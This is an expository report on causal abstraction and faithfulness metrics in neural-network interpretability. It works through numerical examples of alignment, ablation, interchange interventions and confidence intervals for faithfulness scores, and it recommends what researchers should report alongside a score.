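*Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) recounts a famous case from medicine in which a model fails the standard. Experiments seemed to show that raising total cholesterol both increased and decreased the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently. Suppose that LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it. A total of 200 could then be 150 of LDL and 50 of HDL, or 100 of each, and the risk would differ. Setting the total to 200 therefore has no single effect, so no model that contains only total cholesterol and heart disease can satisfy the equation.

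Geiger and colleagues call an exact transformation a constructive abstraction if each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables and the groups don't overlap. When several features share neurons, a researcher can apply a bijective translation and then group the new variables.

### Three ways to leave something out

An alignment between a network and an algorithm always breaks down into three operations, as Geiger and colleagues prove. Their example is a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three hidden neurons:

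neuron 1 = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

neuron 2 = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

neuron 3 = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The output is half the sum of the three neurons' values. For the inputs 5 and 2, the neurons have the values 3, 0 and 7, so the output is 5. This works because the first two neurons always add up to the difference between the inputs, and the sum of two numbers plus their difference is twice the larger one.

Marginalisation removes a variable and connects its causes directly to its effects. If we remove neuron 3, the output becomes half of neuron 1 + neuron 2 + x₁ + x₂.

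A variable merge combines several variables into one. Merging neurons 1 and 2 gives a single variable, Y, whose value is the pair of their activations. For the inputs 5 and 2, Y is (3, 0).

A value merge treats several values of a variable as the same. Geiger and colleagues reduce Y to a truth value, which is true when neuron 1 is positive, meaning that x₁ is larger. (They print the condition as "at least 0", but every ReLU output is at least 0, so it has to be "above 0".) The output rule becomes "x₁ if Y is true, otherwise x₂". The three operations have turned the network into a short algorithm that compares two numbers and outputs the larger.

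This algorithm gives the right output on every input, but the value merge makes it fail the exact standard when we intervene on Y. The following counterexample is not from the paper. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, and we copy Y from a run on 10 and 1, where Y is (9, 0). The network outputs half of 9 + 0 + 1 + 2, which is 6. In the algorithm, the copied value is "true", so the output is x₁, which is 1. If both inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 3, the network and the algorithm agree after the swap for only 19 of the 81 possible choices of base and source.

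The network uses the size of the difference, which the truth value omits. We can fix the algorithm with a milder value merge that replaces the pair with its sum, so that (3, 0) and (0, 3) both become 3. The output is then half of x₁ + x₂ + Y, which agrees with the network after every swap. Adding two quantities was the mistake in the cholesterol model, but it works here because the output depends on the pair only through its sum.

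Philosophers have discussed value merging as a question about causes. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the target is crimson, it would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. "Red" merges values that make no difference to the bird, whereas the truth value in the maximum algorithm merges values that do affect the network.

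The network may still need a variable that marginalisation removes from the description. If we set neuron 3 to zero on the inputs 5 and 2, the output falls from 5 to 1.5. The shorter model remains exact only because ω doesn't cover interventions on neuron 3.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) object that most versions of causal abstraction take the list of relevant variables as given. They think researchers should also intervene on the omitted variables to check that these variables have no influence. The maximum algorithm would fail this test because of neuron 3. The test is appropriate when someone claims that a small part of a network is solely responsible for a behavior. It seems too strict for a description that only skips a step, as the maximum algorithm does.

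### Three choices behind a score

An approximate transformation replaces the demand for equality with a number. To compute it, a researcher has to choose:

- a comparison, which takes two states of the algorithm's variables and gives a number;
- a probability distribution over the interventions that ω covers;
- a summary statistic, such as the mean, that turns the results of all the comparisons into one score.

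For each intervention, the researcher compares the network's translated state with the algorithm's state after the matching intervention. In an exact transformation, the two states are equal.

Geiger and colleagues' definition is unclear about whether higher or lower scores are better. They call the comparison a "distance", although its symbol is short for "similarity", and they accept an algorithm if its score is above a cutoff. That rule makes sense for a similarity, but a distance would have to be below the cutoff, or the worst explanations would pass most easily. So anyone who reports such a score has to state which direction is better.

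They illustrate the definition with addition. A model that adds any two whole numbers represents the network, and a model that adds only multiples of ten represents the algorithm. We translate from the first to the second by rounding every number down to a multiple of ten.

For 42 + 35, the full model gives 77, which rounds down to 70. The tens model adds 40 and 30 and also gets 70. For 47 + 38, the full model gives 85, which rounds down to 80, but the tens model again gets 70. It is wrong by 10 whenever the unit digits carry. A unit digit of 1 carries only with 9, a 2 carries with 8 or 9, and so on up to 9, which carries with every digit except 0. That makes 45 of the 100 possible pairs. If all pairs are equally likely, the mean error is 4.5, and lower is better. (The paper's notation takes the remainder after division by ten where its description calls for rounding down, but the mean error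 is 4.5 either way.)

Other choices of comparison and summary give very different scores for the same two models:

| Score | Result | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 4.5 | Lower |
| Largest error | 10 | Lower |
| Median error | 0 | Lower |
| Share of sums with an error of 5 or more | 45% | Lower |
| Share of sums that match exactly | 55% | Higher |

The median error is zero even though the tens model is wrong almost half the time. A mean error of zero would be much stronger evidence because errors cannot be negative, so a zero mean would rule out errors on every intervention with positive probability.

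The distribution of inputs matters as much as the summary. The tens model is exact if both numbers always end in a digit from 0 to 4, because the units never carry, but it is always wrong by 10 if both numbers always end in 9.

### The average and the worst case

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) had earlier defined approximation by the worst case in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. In their basic definition, a high-level model is an approximate abstraction to within α if its distance from the translated low-level model is at most α for every allowed intervention in all circumstances. The tens model is therefore an approximation to within 10, but not to within 9. A score of zero is equivalent to exact abstraction.

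The mean error and the worst-case error can rank explanations differently. Suppose a second model of addition is right except when both numbers end in 9, where it is wrong by 100. Its mean error is 1, which is lower than the tens model's, but its largest error is 100, which is much higher. The second model is therefore better for estimating typical totals, while the tens model is safer if an error of 100 would be disastrous.

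A maximum ignores how likely an intervention is, so an absurd intervention can decide the result. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room's average temperature to 70°F. One could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody heats a room like this. For such cases, they define a distance that averages over the ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, weighted by their probability, and then takes the maximum over the high-level interventions.

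The equality network has a case like the superheated corner. Suppose the second pair of shapes doesn't match, and we make the first pair unequal by setting neuron 1 to 500 and neuron 2 to 0. The algorithm outputs "true", because neither pair matches. The network's final value is 499 − 0.99 × 501, or 3.01, which means "false". A worst-case test that covered such values would reject an alignment that passes every interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues exclude such cases by translating only activations that some input produces.

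A random sample also gives much more information about the mean score than about the worst case. According to a standard bound that Asiaee uses, about 18,400 trials are enough to estimate a mean score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, if the experimenter fixes the number of trials in advance. Methods that account for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials in Asiaee's experiments. By contrast, after 1,000 random trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of trials would fail, but we know nothing about how bad those failures would be.

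Someone worried about rare failures will search for them instead of sampling at random. The search results contain too many difficult cases, so their average no longer estimates the original score. Asiaee corrects for this by giving less weight to interventions that appear more often in the search than in the original distribution.

Researchers can apply different standards to different inputs. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some inputs, while accuracy matters less for others. An evaluator could measure worst-case faithfulness for the first group and mean faithfulness for the rest. This would be one way to implement Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to grade faithfulness by region of the input space.

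The comparison also depends on its purpose. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, one researcher doesn't care whether a model gets a person's gender right and gives that variable a weight of zero, while another does the same with height. A score that compares only outputs likewise gives every intermediate variable a weight of zero.

A small error in a network's activations can become a large error in the algorithm's variables. Beckers and colleagues show that the size of the final error depends on the order of simplification. If we first build an exact abstraction and then approximate it, the final error is no larger than the approximation's error. If we first approximate the network and then build an exact abstraction of the approximation, the error can grow by a factor that depends on the translation. For example, the two-neuron network described earlier outputs "true" if the sum of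 its activations exceeds 1.8. If an approximation changes the sum from 1.81 to 1.79, the activations barely change, but the output changes from "true" to "false".

### Familiar scores as special cases

Many existing scores are approximate transformations with particular choices filled in. The first four below specify what the experimenter changes. The last two are only comparisons, so the experimenter still has to choose the interventions. Researchers usually report all six as averages.

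| Score | What the experimenter changes | What is compared | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Internal parts, by copying them from other runs | Whether network and algorithm give the same output | Higher |
| LIME fidelity | The input, within a small neighbourhood | Distance between the outputs of two models | Lower |
| Causal scrubbing | Every connection, using values the hypothesis treats as interchangeable | Whether the output stays the same | Higher |
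| Circuit faithfulness | Everything outside the proposed circuit | Whether the behaviour survives | Higher |
| Logit difference, as recovery | Chosen by the experimenter | Lead of one answer over another | Higher |
| KL divergence | Chosen by the experimenter | Two complete output distributions | Lower |

**Interchange intervention accuracy.** If the base and the source are always the same input, the score reduces to ordinary accuracy. More generally, the score depends on how many variables the experimenter swaps. Asiaee describes tests that swap each variable with a fixed probability. With ten variables, about 35% of trials would swap nothing if that probability were 0.1, compared with about one in 1,000 if it were 0.5. A score of 95% is therefore a much stronger result in the second case.

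Interchange intervention accuracy checks only part of the exact standard. In an algorithm with several steps, changing an early variable should also change the later ones. Méloux and colleagues point out that the metric compares only the outputs, so the later variables could have the wrong values without lowering the score.

**LIME fidelity.** LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains a network's decision on one input by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour on similar inputs. For a film review, these might be copies of the review with a few words removed. In the version that Geiger and colleagues formalise, fidelity is the average distance between the simple model's outputs and the network's on these inputs, so lower fidelity means a closer match. The addition example is the same kind of test, because its interventions set only the two numbers to be added.

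The experimenter uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same explanation. The LIME paper presents this as an advantage. This approach reflects an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests of faithfulness, that models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The networks trained to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)" by different algorithms are a counterexample, because they give the same correct answers.

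*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) measures how much such tests can miss. It studies networks that retrieve a value from an image by following a pointer in the same image. Accuracy on new images of the usual kind could not show what a network was reading from them, and the intended explanation mispredicted the outcomes of 52% of a set of small interventions. The paper also proves that, for any explanation chosen from inputs and outputs alone in this setting, some network fits all the observations but contradicts the explanation on at least 36% of these interventions, however many observations there are.

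**Causal scrubbing.** Chan and colleagues (2022) test a hypothesis about a network by replacing as much of the computation as they can while staying consistent with the hypothesis. If a connection doesn't matter under the hypothesis, they take its value from a random input. If it carries some variable under the hypothesis, they take its value from a random input on which that variable is the same. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

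In the equality network, neurons 1 and 2 have the values 0 and 1 when the first pair is (triangle, square), and 1 and 0 when it is (square, triangle). Under the hypothesis, both mean "the pair doesn't match", so scrubbing may replace one with the other. The output stays the same, which supports merging the two values. An interchange intervention could also copy the neurons' values from a run in which the pair does match, but causal scrubbing doesn't do this. Geiger and colleagues note that it never intervenes on the high-level algorithm, which is only used to help select the replacement inputs. A good score therefore shows that the network's output doesn't depend on the distinctions that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, but the method doesn't directly test what would happen if a variable had a different value.

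**Circuit faithfulness.** To test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers ablate all connections outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Geiger and colleagues translate this test into a causal model with three variables: the input, a switch indicating whether the ablation has taken place, and the output. Turning the switch on should leave the output unchanged for the task's inputs.

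This model has no variables for the circuit's intermediate results, so a circuit can get a perfect score without anyone knowing what its parts represent. Unnecessary parts don't lower the score, since the whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit. The score also depends on the replacement values, which may be zeros, averages, noise or activations from another input. In the maximum network with inputs from 1 to 3, setting neuron 3 to zero causes a mean error of 2, while setting it to its average value of 4 causes one of 0.44.

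**Logit difference.** A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. In the text about Anna and Ben, the logit difference is the score for "Anna" minus the score for "Ben". Researchers often compare this difference in three runs. One uses the original text, one uses a corrupted text that changes the answer, and one uses the corrupted text with some internal part copied from the original run. Asiaee writes the share of the original behaviour that the copied part recovers as

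(patched − corrupted) ÷ (original − corrupted)

If the original difference is 3, the corrupted one is −1 and the patched one is 2, the patch restores 3 of the 4 points lost, so the recovery is 75%. In causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause acts, this ratio is the part's indirect effect divided by the total effect. Asiaee also raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1, so a patch that overshoots gets the same score as one that restores the behaviour exactly.

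The logit difference gives more detail than a test of whether the top answer is right, because it records partial changes. But it covers only two words, so if a patch lowered the logits of "Anna" and "Ben" by the same amount, a third name could become the model's answer without changing the score. And since recovery compares a network only with itself, it can show that a part matters but not which variable the part represents.

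**KL divergence.** The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares all the probabilities in two distributions, P and Q:

KL(P, Q) = sum of P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x)) over all outputs x

KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so lower is better. It also depends on their order. If P gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, KL(P, Q) is 0.51 but KL(Q, P) is 0.37.

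The order matters even more when an algorithm gives a single answer with certainty. If P is the algorithm's distribution and the network gives that answer probability p, the divergence is −ln(p), which is the loss that distributed alignment search minimises. In the opposite order, the divergence is infinite unless the network is also certain of that answer.

KL divergence would detect the third name that the logit difference misses. On ordinary inputs, it compares only behaviour, and what we can learn from it about a network's internals depends on the interventions used. *CAuSE* (2025) applies the same interchange intervention to two models, then trains one to match the other by reducing the KL divergence between their outputs.

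Researchers have summarized these comparisons in different ways. According to Méloux and colleagues, Zennaro and colleagues use the worst-case Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, while Zhu and colleagues, like Kekić and colleagues, average the KL divergence over interventions.

Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, each with an explanation that experts agree on and deliberately broken versions of it. Measures that compared only outputs, responses to inputs or the information in internal states did not reliably separate the valid explanations from the broken ones. Causal measures did, but only if they also included interventions on the variables that the explanation left out. The researchers' own measure, which includes such interventions, passed every test and could stabilize after as few as 30 sampled interventions.

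This is good evidence for intervening, and for checking what an explanation omits. It is weaker evidence for their measure, because they also designed the benchmark and built the correct alignment for each system by hand. It also doesn't show that 30 interventions are enough for a large network. Separating a valid explanation from a badly broken one takes far fewer trials than deciding whether a score is 0.95 or 0.96.

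## What a faithfulness score leaves out

An explanation can get a perfect faithfulness score by being nearly trivial. In the GPT-2 small model trained to add three numbers, the algorithm whose only variable is the complete sum scored perfectly in every layer, although it amounts to "the input causes the output".

### How much an explanation claims

Pîslar and colleagues measure how far an explanation goes beyond a trivial algorithm of this kind. They let an explanation use different algorithms for different inputs, and define its strength as

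1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm ÷ all inputs)

In one example, a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. The explanation might be that the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, and Y and Z first when X is from 4 to 6. For larger values of X, the explanation falls back on the trivial algorithm, so its strength is 60%.

To find good combinations, they tested each algorithm on every pair of inputs, swapping in both directions. They then chose a required accuracy and ran a greedy search. For each algorithm, the search collects the inputs on which swaps succeed most often, and stops before the average accuracy falls below the requirement. It assigns the largest collection to its algorithm, then repeats the process with the remaining inputs. It assigns any inputs left at the end to the trivial algorithm.

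They applied this search to the seventh layer of the addition model, where no single non-trivial algorithm was fully accurate. When they required at least 90% accuracy, combinations covered more of the 1,000 inputs than their component algorithms did alone, but this advantage disappeared when they lowered the requirement to 80%.

The figures are clearer for a second task, in which the model evaluates formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". Each formula contains two truth values, an "and" or an "or", and up to three "nots", which gives 64 possible inputs. An algorithm for this task can work outwards from the brackets, or it can first move the outer "not" inside, which turns the example into "X or not Y". In the tenth layer, single algorithms covered at most about half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another 88%. When the required accuracy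 was 80%, every algorithm covered all the inputs by itself.

The same algorithm and alignment can be 80% accurate on the whole task and 100% accurate on half of it, so an accuracy figure is incomplete without the set of inputs it was measured on.

The advantage of combinations is partly built into the search. It begins with the inputs that the best single algorithm can cover and then adds others, so a combination can't cover fewer. The search also tests swaps only between inputs assigned to the same algorithm, so if a combination covers 48 inputs in two groups of 24, only half of the possible swaps among the 48 are tested.

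Strength also doesn't measure how much an algorithm specifies about each input. One of the algorithms for addition specifies only that the layer still stores X. It counts as non-trivial, so it can reach a strength of 100% in an early layer where the model has not added anything yet.

### Where the failures are

A faithfulness score is an average, so it doesn't show where an explanation fails. Suppose we test two explanations on 100 inputs. The first fails whenever the base or the source is one of 10 particular inputs, so it passes 90 × 90 of the 10,000 swaps, or 81%. The second also passes 81%, but its failures are scattered at random. Every swap among the other 90 inputs succeeds for the first explanation, while the largest group of inputs among which every swap succeeds for the second probably has only 13 or 14 members.

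Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe a method for finding such groups of inputs. They discard the inputs that the network gets wrong and link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Finding the largest fully linked group is too slow in general, so they build groups greedily, starting from the ten inputs with the most links. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, which tests whether the boundary between groups holds beyond the sample.

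They first tried the method on a GPT-2 small model trained to compute

(P and Q) or R

where each of P, Q and R is true half the time. They deliberately started with an explanation whose only variable was the final answer. At one position in the text, distributed alignment search (DAS) found a subspace for this variable with an accuracy of about 78%. The inputs split into two groups, according to whether "P and Q" was true.

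This would happen if the subspace stored only R. After a swap, the network combines R from the source with "P and Q" from the base, while the explanation predicts the source's answer. The network's output matches that prediction whenever R is true in the source, which happens half the time. When R is false, they match only if "P and Q" has the same value in both inputs, with probability 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5%. The expected accuracy is therefore 50% + (50% × 62.5%), or about 81%, which is close to the measured score. Within each group, "P and Q" never varies, so every swap should succeed.

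The split suggested that the explanation needed "P and Q" as a separate variable. When Li and colleagues repeated the procedure for that variable, the inputs split again according to P. They conclude that the network computes "P and Q" and then combines it with R, instead of using the equivalent formula "(P or R) and (Q or R)". A score of 78% alone would not have led anyone to this conclusion.

But a high score within a group can be uninformative. In the group where "P and Q" is true, the answer is always "true", so the explanation never predicts a change, and an intervention that did nothing would pass every test.

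This problem affects one of Li and colleagues' main results. They used multi-task DAS to look for the language feature of cities in Llama 3.1 8B, with data from the *RAVEL* benchmark. Accuracy on new examples was only 14.3%, and about 10% of the pairs were linked. The method found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, with around 98% accuracy within each group. They describe the subspace as highly faithful for these two languages. But replacing English with English shouldn't change the answer, so a subspace with no information about language could get the same score. The groups show where the explanation fails, but they are poor evidence that it succeeds anywhere.

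Their experiment on retrieving names from a list is more convincing. Gemma 2 2B reads ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then answers a question like "Who filled a cup?". The proposed explanation is that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the name. Swaps between different positions should therefore change the answer, so a swap that had no effect would fail these tests. Only 24% of the pairs were linked. The group that fitted the explanation consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one, while questions about the middle six mostly fell outside it.

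A simple rule that kept only questions about those four positions was 90% accurate on new inputs, and a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features was 98% accurate. A classifier can raise its score by keeping fewer inputs, so such figures mean little without the share of inputs it keeps. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found the difference between the middle and the ends of the list by inspecting each position, so this experiment confirms that the method can recover a known failure. It is less clear whether the method can find unknown failures in more complicated explanations, because most of the tests used explanations with a single variable.

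### Two inputs that are always equal

Restricting an explanation to certain inputs can also hide the fact that it is false. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on an online forum, describes a network that receives two inputs that are always equal but uses only one of them. The numerical version that follows is this report's own.

A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. A middle neuron copies x₁, and the output copies the middle neuron. The network doesn't use x₂. The true explanation is that the middle neuron stores x₁, and a false one is that it stores x₂. We test both by copying the middle neuron's value from one run into another.

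| Inputs we may use | Swaps | Correct if the neuron stores x₁ | Correct if the neuron stores x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All four combinations | 16 | 16 | 8 |

If we test only on equal inputs, both explanations score 100%. Setting the middle neuron directly to 0 or 1 doesn't distinguish them, because the output copies that neuron under either explanation. If we also allow unequal inputs, the false explanation is wrong whenever x₁ and x₂ differ in the source, and its score falls to 50%.

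The post argues that causal abstraction therefore fails to capture how a network works, and that the puzzle points to a fundamental limitation. One objection is that the two explanations make the same predictions on the permitted inputs, so both should count as valid there. The post replies that we study a network's mechanism partly to predict its behaviour on new inputs, and someone who believed the false explanation would predict the wrong output for (0, 1).

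One reader pointed out that every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs. For any finite set of inputs, we can construct another network that behaves identically on that set and differently elsewhere. The post's author agreed, but said the main point was about misdescribing the mechanism on the original inputs, not failing to generalise. Another reader suggested adding the condition "x₁ = x₂" to the explanation. The author said this would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

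It is true that the condition doesn't make the explanation correct. "x₂ causes the output" implies that changing x₂ alone would change the output, and the condition only rules out testing this. But the problem seems to come more from restricting the interventions than from causal abstraction itself. Anyone who can run the network can usually give it unequal inputs, and then the false explanation fails.

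The puzzle is harder when two properties nearly always occur together in real data, as a city's country and language often do. An experimenter can separate them by writing unusual texts or by changing one property inside the network. But if either method produces activations unlike any in ordinary runs, a critic can dismiss the result as an artefact. The experimenter then has to decide whether the explanation is meant to cover such cases, and tell readers what they decided.

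### What the experimenter puts in

Even with fixed inputs, the score depends on the replacement values, as in the example of the maximum network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024, as Asiaee recounts, that measures of circuit faithfulness are sensitive to the ablation method, which makes studies difficult to compare.

An original example shows how the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a network's output is the sum of three parts. Part A is always 10, part B is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and part C varies widely. One proposed circuit leaves out A, and another leaves out B.

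| Replacement for the omitted part | Mean error without A | Mean error without B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 1 |
| Its average value | 0 | 1 |
| Its value on a random input | 0 | 1 |

The circuit that leaves out B is more faithful under ablation with zeros, while the circuit that leaves out A is more faithful under the other two methods. The rankings differ because part A is necessary for the right output but carries no information about the input. Its necessity matters to a researcher who wants to delete unneeded parts, and its lack of information matters to one who wants to know how the network distinguishes inputs.

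Shared benchmarks remove some of this variation. *MIB*, the 2025 benchmark on which DAS was best at locating causal variables, scores every method on the same tasks, so its rankings are fairer than a comparison of scores from separate papers. The rankings still depend on the interventions the benchmark uses.

The number of parts changed at once also matters. Asiaee trained a network with 512 neurons in its second hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits, then compressed that layer to 256 units in several ways. To test a compressed version, Asiaee replaced the values of a random selection of its units with their values from a run on another image, did the same in the original network, and checked whether both networks gave the same digit.

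| How the 256 units were chosen | Agreement when each unit is swapped with probability 0.1 | Agreement when the probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the most variable activations | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Units merged by learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| At random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

All three versions look excellent under the lighter test, which changes about 26 units, but none does under the heavier one, which changes about 128. Neither test is obviously the right one. Both networks may keep giving the original digit in the lighter test because most units are unchanged. The heavier test combines half the units from each of two images, so the activations may be unlike those of any real image.

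The heavier test can also erase differences between methods. When only 128 units remained, merging units scored 95.6% in the light test, while keeping the most variable units scored 91.7%. In the heavy test, keeping the most variable units scored one point higher than merging, well within the margin of error.

How outputs were compared mattered mainly in the heavy test. With swap probabilities up to 0.2, three comparison methods gave scores between 0.94 and 0.99, with no clear difference among them. At 0.5, one compressed network scored 0.674 when Asiaee compared the predicted digits and 0.578 with a version of KL divergence bounded between 0 and 1.

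### Parts that supposedly do nothing

An explanation usually covers a small part of a network and implies that the rest doesn't matter. Tests that intervene only on the part it covers cannot check this. Méloux and colleagues built a simple example in which the explanation is that x determines m, and m determines the output. The system also has two variables, a and b, that the explanation leaves out. In the faulty case, the output is actually

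m or (exactly one of a and b)

In ordinary runs a and b are equal, so the second part is false and the output equals m. The explanation still predicts the output correctly if we intervene on x or m, or if we change a and b together. But if m is 0 and we change a alone, the output becomes 1, although the explanation predicts 0. If we set a and b by separate coin tosses, and m is 0 half the time, the explanation is wrong in a quarter of the trials.

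The experimenter has to intervene on supposedly inert variables because a variable can be inactive in every ordinary run and still be able to affect the output. This matters to anyone who plans to modify the network or use it on unfamiliar inputs, since either could activate such a variable.

The example is one of six controlled tests, each comparing a correct explanation with one that has a particular fault. Méloux and colleagues report how their causal measure performed with and without interventions on omitted variables, and how it compared with interchange intervention accuracy.

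| Fault in the explanation | Interchange intervention accuracy | Their measure, without omitted variables | Their measure, with omitted variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a resource that affects an animal population | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Leaves out a backup route | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Gives an intermediate variable the wrong value | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Treats a side effect as a cause of the output | Detected | Detected | Detected |
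| Is wrong about a state that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Treats a cause of the output as a side effect | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The wrong intermediate value shows what a swap cannot reveal. The system computes m = 2x and then adds 3. The faulty explanation is that m = 3x, and that the output is two thirds of m plus 3. If x is 3, m is 6 in the system and 9 in the explanation, but the output is 9 in both. Copying m from another run also gives matching outputs, because each model copies its own value. Only setting m to a definite number exposes the difference. With m at 6, the system outputs 9 and the explanation predicts 7. (Someone could defend the explanation by saying that it measures m in different units. It is wrong only if the alignment requires both models to use the same number.)

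The last two results for interchange intervention accuracy are the reverse of what its usual definition implies. By that definition, an interchange intervention copies values only from ordinary runs, so the measure should miss a mistake about a state that no input produces. It should detect the mistake of treating a cause as a side effect, because copying the cause changes the system's output but not the predicted one. The benchmark's version of the measure therefore probably differs from the usual one, which makes the comparison weak evidence about how interchange interventions perform in practice.

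The backup route strengthens the case for testing omitted variables because it shows directly why the other tests fail. There is less evidence from realistic systems. Only two of the ten systems in the main benchmark, a logic circuit and a model of gene regulation, have any omitted variables, so the two versions of the measure are equivalent on the other eight.

Testing omitted variables can also make a correct explanation look worse. In the test with the unreachable state, random changes to omitted variables sometimes pushed the system close to that state even when the explanation was correct, so it took more trials to tell the correct explanation from the faulty one. As with ablation, the experimenter has to choose how large to make these changes.

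### Trials and stopping points

A score from a finite number of trials is an estimate, and researchers often watch it while an experiment runs. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they chose the number of trials in advance. If they stop when the result looks good, the interval no longer has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

Asiaee proposes using intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. One way to construct them is to imagine betting against a possible value of the true score. Suppose we want to show that an explanation's accuracy is above 90%. We start with a capital of 1 and bet on each trial. A trial with result B, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, multiplies the capital by

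1 + λ × (B − 0.9)

where λ is the size of the bet. If the true accuracy is 90%, the bet is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So if it does reach 20, we can reject 90% with 95% confidence, even if we checked after every trial.

With a bet of 0.5, the largest that Asiaee allows, each success multiplies the capital by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. An explanation that never fails therefore takes 62 trials to bring the capital to 20, and each failure cancels about 12 successes. In the experiments, Asiaee similarly needed 64 trials to show that the compressed network with the most variable units was at least 90% accurate in the light test. An older method, whose intervals ignore how much the results vary, needed 1,141 trials.

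The betting method saves the most trials when scores are consistent. In a test on GPT-2 small, Asiaee measured how well circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads restored the model's preference for the right name in sentences about two people. The betting method needed 102 trials to show that the 13-head circuit recovered at least 90% of the behaviour, while the older method needed 1,875.

Precise intervals also show when a difference is too small to support a conclusion. The 3-head circuit recovered 96.4% and the 13-head circuit 97.2%. Even after 2,000 trials, each score had a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so the intervals overlapped slightly. Comparing the circuits on the same trials might reveal a difference.

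The guarantee covers one explanation chosen in advance. Someone who tests 100 circuits and reports the best one is likely to have picked a lucky result. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by 100, so the capital has to reach 2,000 instead of 20. In the example above, that takes 156 successes in a row instead of 62.

In Asiaee's tests, a search that learned from earlier failures took more trials than random sampling when corrected to keep the estimated average unbiased. The search took a median of 118 trials to show that one compressed network was less than 70% accurate, while random sampling took 88. To show that another network was at least 90% accurate, the search took 3,800 trials and random sampling took 1,217. These medians come from only five runs each, but they give no reason to prefer a targeted search for estimating an average. Such a search may still be useful for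 finding examples to study.

Finding a rare error takes many random trials. Méloux and colleagues tested this on transformers constructed to rank the numbers in a list. Their faulty explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which has a 1 in 15 chance of happening in a random list of 15 numbers. The number of trials needed to detect the fault grew in proportion to the length of the list, because the error was proportionally rarer in longer lists. It did not depend on the size of the network.

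All these guarantees depend on conditions that a researcher can check. The score must have a known range, such as 0 to 1. The inputs must be independent draws from a stated population, and the interventions must follow a stated rule. The researcher must also fix the alignment before the trials begin, to avoid overfitting. Even then, the guarantees cover only how accurately the score is estimated, so a flexible map that fits a random network perfectly would pass with high confidence.

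### What to report with a score

Asiaee's checklist asks researchers to state the population of inputs, the rule for choosing interventions and the quantity they average, and to report an interval along with the score. They should also disclose any targeted sampling and any selection among several candidates. The problems with trivial explanations, uneven failures and omitted parts call for a few more items. A reader who wants to compare two scores needs to know:

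- the algorithm, the alignment and the kind of map allowed, with the number of alternatives the researcher tried;
- which inputs the researcher excluded, and how accuracy varies among the rest;
- how many parts each intervention changes, and where the new values come from;
- whether the researcher also intervened on the parts that the explanation leaves out;
- how the outputs are compared, and what a trivial explanation or an intervention that does nothing would score;
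- the number of trials, the margin of error and the rule for stopping.

In the light test, which used pairs of images of handwritten digits and swapped each of the 256 retained units with probability 0.1, the best compressed network gave the same digit as the original network in 99.0% of trials. After 252 trials, Asiaee could conclude with 95% confidence that the true figure was at least 95%, if we ignore that this network was the best of several candidates. The test did not intervene separately on the discarded units, and an average over all digits could hide a problem with one of them. The most useful comparison for the 99.0% is probably the 95.4% scored by keeping 256 units at random.
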